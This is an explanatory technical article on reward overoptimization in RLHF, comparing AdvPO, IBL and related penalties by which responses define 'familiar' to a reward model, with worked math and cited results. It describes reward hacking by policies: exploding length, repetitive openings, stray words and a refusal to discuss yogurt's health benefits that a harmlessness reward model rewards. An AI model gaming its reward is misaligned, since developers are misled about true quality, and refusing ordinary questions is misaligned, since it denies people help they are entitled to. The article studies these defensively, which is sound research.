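# Which Data Should Define "Familiar" for a Reward Model: Labelled Preference Pairs, Reference-Policy Samples or Behavior-Policy Support

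## Why a reward model needs a reference set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are most reliable on answers similar to the ones people compared, but the language model tends to drift away from those answers during training. Several methods therefore reduce the reward of any answer that is far from a chosen collection of responses, called the reference set, though they differ in which responses they include.

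### From human comparisons to a reward

The standard pipeline has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the SFT policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

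Reward modelling follows. For each of about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36). A labelled pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The reward model r assigns each response a number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into a probability:

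P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that either one is preferred over the other is 50%. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Training minimizes −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

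This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score has no natural zero and doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Deciding whether to trust a score therefore requires information beyond the score itself. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score three public preference datasets. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the paper warns against ranking the datasets by those figures.

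In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT policy generates responses to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. No human labels these responses. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for departing from the SFT policy, so that the policy π trains on

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

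where λ sets the penalty's strength and π₀ is the reference policy, the policy from which the penalty measures departure. Here π₀ is the SFT policy. The average of the logarithm, over responses that π itself produces, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), with y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π₀. A response with probability 0.001 under π₀ and 0.1 under π has a log ratio of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Language models write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. If π can produce a response that has zero probability under π₀, the divergence is infinite.

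Learned rewards are used for a narrower range of tasks now than in 2022. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passing unit test, have become the standard. Preference reward models remain useful for open-ended work like counseling and fiction, where no program can verify quality and a written rubric captures only what its writer thought of. The report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes combining fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write out an evaluation. It rates the score-producing models as more open to exploitation than the language models. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of eight training stages for the same reason, since the policy does less damage if it spends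 less time training against a reward it can game.

### Overoptimization

On comparisons like those it trained on, a reward model can predict people's preferences about as well as another person can. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But when reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise the reward model's score, past some point the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is called overoptimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but that reward no longer reflects what people wanted.

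Observing this requires measuring true quality at many points during training, and human labels at that volume cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the problem with a simulation that later experiments have copied. They replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are called proxy rewards. They then optimized against the proxy reward and used the gold reward only to monitor the results.

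They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold reward with

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

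reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gains, and β sets the eventual loss. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β) and then declines. Larger proxies had smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to a shift in the responses, which leave the distribution on which the proxy was trained. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than any in those pairs. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would go into selecting responses that the noise happened to favor, so the gold reward would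 rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it would still rise.

Distance from a reference set may reveal that a response lies outside the data, but it cannot reveal noise in the scores of ordinary responses or a systematic bias in the labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a likely example of such bias, in which a harmlessness reward model rewards a policy for refusing to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, while a separately trained reward model penalizes the same refusal. Refusals are presumably common in harmlessness data, so this one may be close to the labelled pairs and still have the wrong score.

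Overoptimization still happens with better models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps against reward models for clinical counseling and for creative writing, and tracked quality on outside benchmarks. Both reward scores climbed throughout, but the counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counseling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless on its own and might look familiar, so a distance computed one response at a time could easily miss that the opening had become too frequent.

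How far a policy can safely go also depends on the amount of labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gold reward grows roughly as √min(K, log M). Adding labels therefore extends the safe range very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. That form fitted the peak gold rewards well, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

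Their proof treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent, so the comparisons carry no information about a response they don't include, and the best estimate of its reward is the overall average. Real reward models do generalize from one response to another, though how far is an open question. The extreme case still shows why the labelled pairs are the natural first candidate for a reference set, since the reward model's information about gold rewards comes from them.

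### Measuring the distance of a single response

KL divergence compares two whole policies. To judge a single response, a method can use the log ratio from the penalty above or the reward model's internal numbers. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by taking the SFT model, removing the last layer, which turns these internal numbers into next-token predictions, and training the model to output one score instead. The response's embedding, e, is the list of numbers used to compute that score, often thousands of them, usually taken at the response's final token. Responses that the reward model processes similarly have embeddings close together.

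Ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings treats every direction alike, which is a poor fit for data that vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(e) = √( (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance depends on a center μ and a metric Σ⁻¹. The distance is measured from μ, which is typically the average embedding of the reference set. The metric determines how much each direction counts. It is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely a dataset spreads in each direction and how the directions vary together. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean.

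If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, uncorrelated direction, a response 2 units from the center is at distance 1 along the first but distance 4 along the second, because the data rarely lie that far out in that direction. If the data don't vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry.

The center and the metric can come from different data. For example, μ could be the average of the SFT policy's outputs and Σ the spread of the labelled pairs. Distance would then be measured from the policy's average output, in units set by the spread of the labelled pairs.

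Borrowing the embedding from the reward model has a weakness. If the model is insensitive to a feature that matters to people, such as whether a cited source exists, then an honest answer and a fabricated one can have nearly the same embedding. They will then get nearly the same score and distance, whichever reference set supplies μ and Σ.

### Near the labelled pairs, or near the starting policy

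The choice of reference set hardly matters in the standard recipe, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes. Both responses in each labelled pair are sampled from the SFT policy, which is also the reference policy, so a response typical of the labelled pairs is also typical of the reference policy.

In practice, the responses often come from more than one policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from supervised policies, but some used responses from policies already trained with PPO. Public datasets are much more varied. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses drawn from several language models and scored by GPT-4. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws its candidate responses from 30 models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.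 For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs selected from public collections that span more than 40 sources.

Chang and colleagues used one of those Skywork models off the shelf to train their own policy, which was built on a different company's base model. Nothing ensured that the labelled pairs resembled the policy's responses. The policy's win rates on two sets of open-ended prompts still rose by 6 and 14 percentage points. However, the reward model could not score responses consistently on the complex prompts of one dataset, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following.

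Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The labelled pairs come from older chatbots, which would answer in two or three plain sentences. The SFT policy, from which RL training starts, learned from newer material and produces a long guide with headings, a table of fabrics and warnings. Such a guide is typical of that policy, so the KL penalty on it is small. But no labeler compared two such guides, so the reward model has to extrapolate its score from short answers. Real datasets can differ this much in length. Among those that Chang and colleagues examined, preferred responses averaged 79 tokens in one and 1,055 in another.

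If the reference set is the SFT policy's outputs, the guide keeps its full reward, whether or not that reward is correct. If the reference set is the labelled pairs, the guide loses reward from the first training step, and the policy moves toward the short answers on which the reward model has evidence. This shift makes the policy worse if people would prefer the guide. Which penalty is better depends on whether the reward model's errors grow with distance from the pairs, with distance from the starting policy, or with neither distance.

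Existing methods use different reference sets. AdvPO builds its distance from the labelled pairs, IBL from the SFT policy's outputs, and BSPO from the support of a behavior policy, meaning the next tokens to which a model fitted to the labelled responses assigns a reasonable probability.

The classic simulations can't show whether labelled pairs or reference-policy samples should define "familiar", because the two cover largely the same region. Gao and colleagues had the gold model label pairs of the policy's own responses, and Aouad and colleagues sampled every response in their pairs from the fixed reference policy. Distinguishing the two definitions requires labelled pairs from another source and a gold score for each response, to check whether more distant responses have larger gaps between proxy and gold scores. A better final policy would be weaker evidence, since any penalty that slows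 training can delay the decline in gold score without identifying which responses are scored wrongly.

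## Distance to the labelled pairs: the AdvPO method

AdvPO (Adversarial Policy Optimization) measures familiarity by distance to the labelled pairs used to train the reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a lightweight alternative to ensembles. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same labels, and wide disagreement among their scores suggests that a score is unreliable. The developer has to keep every member in memory during reinforcement learning, whereas AdvPO needs one reward model and one matrix computed from that model's training data.

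### A score from the last layer

The reward model's last layer multiplies the embedding e by weights w to give the reward r = wᵀe. Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding is more reliable than the weights, because the embedding draws on pretraining over a huge body of text, while the weights depend entirely on the labelled pairs. They cite earlier experiments in which refitting only a network's last layer on cleaner data made it much less reliant on misleading cues. AdvPO therefore focuses on error in w.

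It begins with a matrix that sums up every response in the labelled pairs, chosen and rejected alike:

M_D = λ₀I + Σ eeᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ₀ is a small constant that keeps M_D invertible (it has nothing to do with the KL strength λ). The uncertainty score of a new response with embedding e is

U = b √( eᵀ M_D⁻¹ e )

where b is a positive number that is the same for every response.

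Suppose embeddings have only two entries, 99 labelled responses have the embedding (1, 0), 3 have (0, 1), and λ₀ = 1. Then M_D has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) gets a score of 0.1b, one at (0, 1) gets 0.5b, and one at (0, 2) gets b.

This is a Mahalanobis distance centered at zero, with M_D in place of the covariance matrix. M_D is a sum, not an average, so the score also falls as the dataset grows. Doubling the number of labelled responses of each kind would cut the scores in the example by 24 to 29%.

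### Why the bound needs the data that trained the weights

The score comes from an upper bound on the reward model's error. Here ŵ denotes the fitted weights, w* the weights that would give the true reward, and ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv) the length of v as measured by a matrix A. The derivation has three steps.

1. The true reward of a response equals w*ᵀe plus a remainder that stays below some constant.

2. With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones: ‖w* − ŵ‖ measured by M_D is at most b. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where many labelled embeddings point and wide where few do. In the example above, with b = 1, the first weight is within 0.1 of its true value and the second within 0.5.

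3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the linear part of the reward satisfies

|w*ᵀe − ŵᵀe| ≤ ‖w* − ŵ‖_{M_D} · ‖e‖_{M_D⁻¹} ≤ b √( eᵀ M_D⁻¹ e )

Step 1 makes the strong assumption that the network is infinitely wide and its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another, and a positive definite matrix roughly means that no training example is redundant. In the infinite-width limit, training hardly changes the network's internal features, so the network behaves like a linear model. Real reward models are finite, and developers usually train all their layers. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that earlier work on fine-tuning language models made similar assumptions and got useful results.

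They also drop the remainder from the score, arguing that a constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses. But only the upper limit on the remainder is constant. The remainder itself can vary between responses, and it includes errors from the lower layers. For example, if the embedding misses fabricated citations, the score doesn't reflect the resulting error.

Step 3 would work with any positive definite matrix A in place of M_D. The labelled pairs enter through step 2, since they are the only evidence about w*. Someone could build A from unlabelled outputs of the SFT policy, and ‖e‖_{A⁻¹} would still be a sensible distance, but nothing would then limit how far w* lies from ŵ as measured by A. A million extra unlabelled responses would shrink the score in the directions they cover without making the weights any more accurate. (IBL, the subject of the next section, does use the covariance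 of SFT outputs, so it needs a different justification.)

### What a comparison can establish

The theory behind step 2 has an older and more careful form. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed a reward that is exactly linear in fixed, known features, which removes the need for infinite width. They showed that the fitted weights converge to the true ones, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. Their matrix differs from M_D in one important way. It averages over the difference between the two embeddings in each pair:

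Σ_D = (1/n) Σ (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)ᵀ

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score difference, here wᵀ(e⁺ − e⁻), so a label carries no information about any feature that the two responses share.

Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses at (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first. Suppose the labelled data consists of 10,000 pairs like this. M_D then includes 20,000 responses with a 1 in the first position, so AdvPO's score for a response at (1, 0) is about 0.01b. But changing the first weight would not affect the fit to any label, so no fixed b can guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

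Zhang and colleagues borrow step 2 from the theory of generalized linear bandits, in which each observation gives information about one embedding. A comparison gives information about the difference between two embeddings, and their proof doesn't deal with directions in which the paired responses never differ. M_D can therefore overstate how much the labels have established. For example, if both answers in every labelled pair use about the same amount of formatting, the pairs contain plenty of formatted answers but no evidence about whether people like formatting. A policy that adds more and more formatting would then count as more familiar under M_D than the labels justify.

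Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) derive a third matrix in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by approximating the probability distribution of the weights given the labels. This matrix also uses differences, but multiplies each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the preferred response wins. The factor is 0.25 for a pair with equal scores and about 0.045 for a pair with a score gap of 3, because a comparison with a highly predictable result provides little information about the exact weights.

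Zhu and colleagues also showed why a method should use such a bound. They constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it gets. A pessimistic policy, which picks the response with the best worst-case reward inside the ellipsoid, has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Its guarantee depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the responses of a good policy, not everything a policy might write.

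### From a score to a penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested subtracting U from each response's reward, which is the obvious way to use it, but AdvPO applies the pessimism to the policy as a whole. It searches for the policy with the highest average reward under the least favorable weights in the ellipsoid, measuring that reward relative to a set of reference responses. These can be any acceptable answers to the same prompts.

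Let g be the gap between the two average embeddings:

g = E[e(policy)] − E[e(reference responses)]

For a given weight vector w, the policy's average advantage over the reference responses is gᵀw. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again gives the lowest value that this can take inside the ellipsoid:

minimum of gᵀw = gᵀŵ − b ‖g‖_{M_D⁻¹}

The minimum occurs at w = ŵ − b M_D⁻¹g / ‖g‖_{M_D⁻¹}, so no search over reward models is necessary. After adding the KL penalty and dropping the reference responses' fitted reward, which no change in the policy can affect, AdvPO maximizes

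E[ŵᵀe(policy)] − b ‖ E[e(policy)] − E[e(reference responses)] ‖_{M_D⁻¹} − λ KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

In the two-entry example, suppose the reference responses average (2, 0). A policy that averages (4, 0) has moved 2 units in the well-covered direction and gets a penalty of 0.2b. A policy that averages (2, 1) has moved only 1 unit, in the other direction, but gets a penalty of 0.5b.

Averaging the responses before measuring their distance makes the penalty milder, because the length of an average vector is never more than the average of the vectors' lengths. If half of a policy's responses are at (2, 3) and half at (2, −3), the average is (2, 0) and the penalty is zero, although every response is 1.5b from the reference average. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and they are right when the goal is to estimate the policy's average reward. Any error in the second weight that inflates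 the reward at (2, 3) deflates it by the same amount at (2, −3), so subtracting the worst case from both would assume errors that cannot occur together.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't use only the average. It makes each response more or less likely according to its own reward, and the same error would push the policy towards (2, 3). The penalty would start to grow once the average had moved in that direction. AdvPO lowers the reward of each response by b eᵀM_D⁻¹g / ‖g‖_{M_D⁻¹}, which depends on the response's own embedding, so Ono and colleagues slightly overstate their objection that a penalty of this type treats reliable and unreliable responses alike. But the direction g is the same for every response, so a response that is unusual in some other way gets no extra penalty for it.

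In principle, the desired confidence level should determine b, but Zhang and colleagues tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 and kept the value that combined high validation reward with uncertainty that levelled off late in training. b² limits the squared length of w* − ŵ under M_D, which is essentially the sum of the squared reward errors over all labelled responses. In their simulation on the Anthropic HH dataset, the reward model trained on about 150,000 responses, so taking M_D as defined, b² = 15 allows a typical error of only 0.01 per response. The true weights are very unlikely to lie in so small an ellipsoid. The probability guarantee therefore no longer applies, and in practice b sets the strength of a penalty whose shape comes from the labelled pairs.

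### Three anchors in one objective

AdvPO's objective uses three sets of responses. It takes the metric M_D⁻¹ from the labelled pairs, the center from the reference responses, and the anchor for the KL term from the SFT policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest using either annotated good responses or SFT outputs for the center. In their simulation, they used the chosen responses from the half of the preference data that the reward model had not been trained on.

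The effect of the center is clearest in the red wine example, where the labelled pairs contain short answers and the SFT policy writes long guides. With short chosen answers as the center, g points from short answers to guides when training begins. AdvPO penalizes the guides and pulls the policy towards short answers, while the KL term pulls it back. With SFT outputs as the center, g and the penalty are both zero at the start, so the guides keep their full reward. The metric M_D still comes entirely from short answers, but it only determines how much the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the guides. Building the metric from labelled pairs therefore doesn't make the penalty lowest at those pairs.

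Both centers are consistent with the theory because the bound applies to the estimated improvement over the reference responses. A policy that writes exactly like the SFT policy has zero improvement over it, whatever the error in the weights. The bound doesn't measure whether the long guides were good in the first place.

Zhu and colleagues had already chosen the center separately from the metric. Their pessimistic estimator subtracts an arbitrary vector v from every embedding, which can greatly change the bound but never changes which response has the higher fitted reward. With v at zero, their bound for the response at (1, 1) grows without limit as λ₀ shrinks, because the first weight is unknown. With v at (1, 0), the unknown weight cancels and the bound stays below 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting v to the most common embedding in the data.

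AdvPO sets v to an average over good answers. The theory also supports this choice, since the guarantee is tightest when v is close to the best policy's responses. Because both sides use the same prompts, features that depend only on the prompt cancel in g, which removes one source of the directions that M_D wrongly counts as well covered. These features don't cancel in U, the score for a single response, because it has no center.

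Zhang and colleagues also argue for including reference responses because the method can become too pessimistic without them. They say the references guide it well as long as the references' average true reward is positive. But the reward has no natural zero, so "positive" is hard to interpret here, and the argument from differences is more convincing.

### Does the score track the reward's error?

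Zhang and colleagues tested the score in a simulation like the one Gao and colleagues introduced. The policy and the proxy reward model were versions of Llama-7B, and the gold models had 13 billion parameters. The datasets were Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant, and TL;DR, which has summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers relabelled the existing pairs with the gold model, then mislabelled 30% of them at random. They trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimization as possible, and recorded gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty every 10 steps.

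The uncertainty score rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both datasets. The conference version of the paper, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, adds the correlations:

| Measure of uncertainty | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO's score, one 7B reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement among three 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
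| Disagreement among three 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Correlations this close to 1 almost certainly describe averages over many responses as training went on. During training, the gap between proxy and gold reward widens and the policy moves away from its starting point, so any quantity that rises steadily will correlate with the gap. Even the number of training steps would probably correlate well. A high correlation therefore shows that the score can warn of overoptimization in a run, but it doesn't show that the score can tell which of two responses written at the same step has the larger reward error.

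Some of the evidence goes beyond a shared upward trend. The 3B ensemble's disagreement moved the wrong way on TL;DR, so not every measure of uncertainty tracks the gap between proxy and gold reward. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for attaching uncertainty to predictions, to 2,000 training embeddings. On TL;DR, its uncertainty climbed sharply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed, while AdvPO's score did not. AdvPO's score also continued to track the gap when they repeated the experiment with 3B policies and reward models.

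This simulation came close to comparing the two main candidates for a reference set, the labelled pairs and the SFT policy's outputs. The responses in Anthropic HH came from an unnamed language model, while the policy started from a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations that users had posted to ShareGPT.com. The two candidates therefore had different sources, and every response could get a gold score. Zhang and colleagues could have compared them directly by also computing the distance from SFT outputs, but they compared their score only with ensembles and Gaussian processes.

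### What the win rates show about the center

In the same simulation, AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small where PPO overoptimized. Zhang and colleagues then ran a practical test with human labels and a KL strength of 0.05, using 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 compared the two policies' responses twice, with the order swapped. Three people decided cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied or lost.

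| AdvPO's opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each reward | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| PPO with an ensemble of three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60 / 7 / 33 |

On TL;DR the reference responses made a large difference. AdvPO beat both ordinary PPO and the version without reference responses by 57 points, which suggests that the ellipsoid contributed little there without them. On Anthropic HH, AdvPO beat the version without reference responses by 73 wins to 61, a difference that would often arise by chance between equally good policies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the references, which were consistently good on TL;DR and uneven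 on Anthropic HH.

Much of the benefit of good reference responses may come from subtracting their reward from the policy's, rather than from where they place the center of the uncertainty penalty. PPO with reference responses does this subtraction on each prompt and has no uncertainty penalty. In theory the subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged, but it removes differences between easy and hard prompts from the training signal, which can make learning steadier. AdvPO's lead on TL;DR was 16 points against this method (55 wins to 39) instead of 57, and on 100 prompts a 16-point lead could also be luck.

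The way checkpoints were selected also favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. This was presumably the learned reward, which overoptimization inflates, since the test had no gold reward. For AdvPO, they looked for a high validation reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Applying the AdvPO rule to ordinary PPO would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing a better checkpoint. They collected the human judgments only once, so the win rates have no error bars.

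None of the comparisons tests the choice of labelled pairs for the metric, because every variant with an ellipsoid used the same M_D. Zhang and colleagues did not replace it with the covariance of SFT outputs, Zhu and colleagues' matrix of differences, or the identity matrix, which would treat all directions alike. PPO with U subtracted from each reward beat ordinary PPO by 33.5% to 27% on Anthropic HH and 50% to 30% on TL;DR. A penalty based on M_D can therefore help, but one based on another matrix might have helped as much.

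### A reimplementation in 2026

Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own version to compare with a new method. They tested it on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. A gold model judged each policy's responses against reference answers, with these win rates in percent:

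| Dataset and model | SFT policy | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 |

AdvPO helped most where the baseline did worst. It more than doubled the win rate for the smallest Pythia model, made no difference for the 3B Qwen model on TL;DR, and hurt the 1.5B one. On AlpacaFarm, where reinforcement learning had made the policy worse, AdvPO left it about where it had started. The researchers chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do. Two of the AdvPO results on TL;DR come from a single run.

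Their own method, SignCert-PO, uses no labelled pairs. For each response, it divides the reward's distance from the group average by the embedding's straight-line distance from the group's average embedding. If the ratio is small, a slight change in the weights could turn an above-average response into a below-average one, so the method gives that response less influence. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO reached 60.0%, against 47.0% for AdvPO. A simplified version that ignored embeddings and used only the reward's distance from the group average reached 54.3%, so it also did better in this setting than AdvPO, which measures distance from the labelled pairs.

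That result doesn't settle the case against M_D. Ono and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, took the labelled pairs from the starting policy's responses, so a metric built from SFT outputs would have been nearly the same.

They also object that AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which a developer who downloads someone else's reward model often doesn't have. AdvPO needs only M_D, though, which for a 7B Llama model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The publisher of a reward model could release that table without the pairs, and could add new terms to it after collecting more labels. A developer without M_D or the data can't compute AdvPO's metric, but can still sample from the SFT policy if they have it.

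## Distance to the SFT policy's outputs: the IBL method

IBL (Information Bottleneck Latent regularization) penalizes a response for its distance from the SFT policy's outputs, which a developer can generate without human labels. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* after noticing that responses with typical signs of reward hacking (also called overoptimization) lay far from ordinary SFT responses in the embeddings of one kind of reward model. They also argue that the penalty is equivalent to the pessimism behind AdvPO. That argument requires the labelled pairs to come from the SFT policy, but in their main experiments the pairs came from other models.

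### A reward model with a bottleneck

IBL uses the embeddings of InfoRM, a reward model that Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *InfoRM* (2024). An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of numbers, some of which reflect features that have little to do with quality, such as length. InfoRM first compresses them to 128 or 256 "latent" numbers. An encoder, which is the language model plus one extra layer, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number. The model draws the number from that normal distribution, and a small network called the decoder turns all the latent numbers into a score. Training maximizes

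log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − β [ K(y⁺) + K(y⁻) ]

where K(y) is the KL divergence between the response's latent distribution and a standard normal distribution. For one latent number with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

If the encoder gives every response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, K is zero, but the latent number is pure noise. If it distinguishes one response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, K for that response is 3.8, and the penalty is 0.38 after multiplying by 0.1, the β that worked best. Training therefore favors keeping a feature only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

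When both used Llama2-7B, InfoRM and an ordinary reward model did about equally well on held-out Anthropic helpfulness pairs (73.7% and 73.6% correct). On RewardBench, which has pairs from other sources, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the ordinary model 64.9%. InfoRM's advantage there was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B (78.5% against 77.3%).

Compression can also make the distance miss more kinds of error, because it removes information that doesn't help to predict the labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the crowdworkers who labelled Anthropic's HH dataset did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Whether a link works therefore doesn't help to predict those labels, so InfoRM's training objective favours discarding that information.

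### From SFT responses to a penalty

Before reinforcement learning, the developer samples responses from the SFT policy, runs them through InfoRM's encoder, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of their latent vectors. During training, a response with latent vector s receives the reward

r(x, y) − γ √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of 0.1 worked best. The center and the metric both come from SFT outputs. Because μ and Σ stay fixed, computing the penalty doesn't require running the SFT policy again during training.

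If each SFT response has 128 normally distributed latent numbers, a typical one lies at a distance of about 11.3 (the square root of 128) and loses 1.1 points of reward. Only 1% lie beyond 13.0, where the penalty is 1.3, so the penalty hardly differs among ordinary responses. A response at a distance of 40 loses 4.0 points, 2.9 more than the typical SFT response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the two were otherwise evenly matched, this gap would give the distant response a 95% chance of losing.

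In the red wine example, a two-sentence answer like those in the labelled pairs could be far from μ, so IBL may penalize the kind of answer the reward model has the most evidence about.

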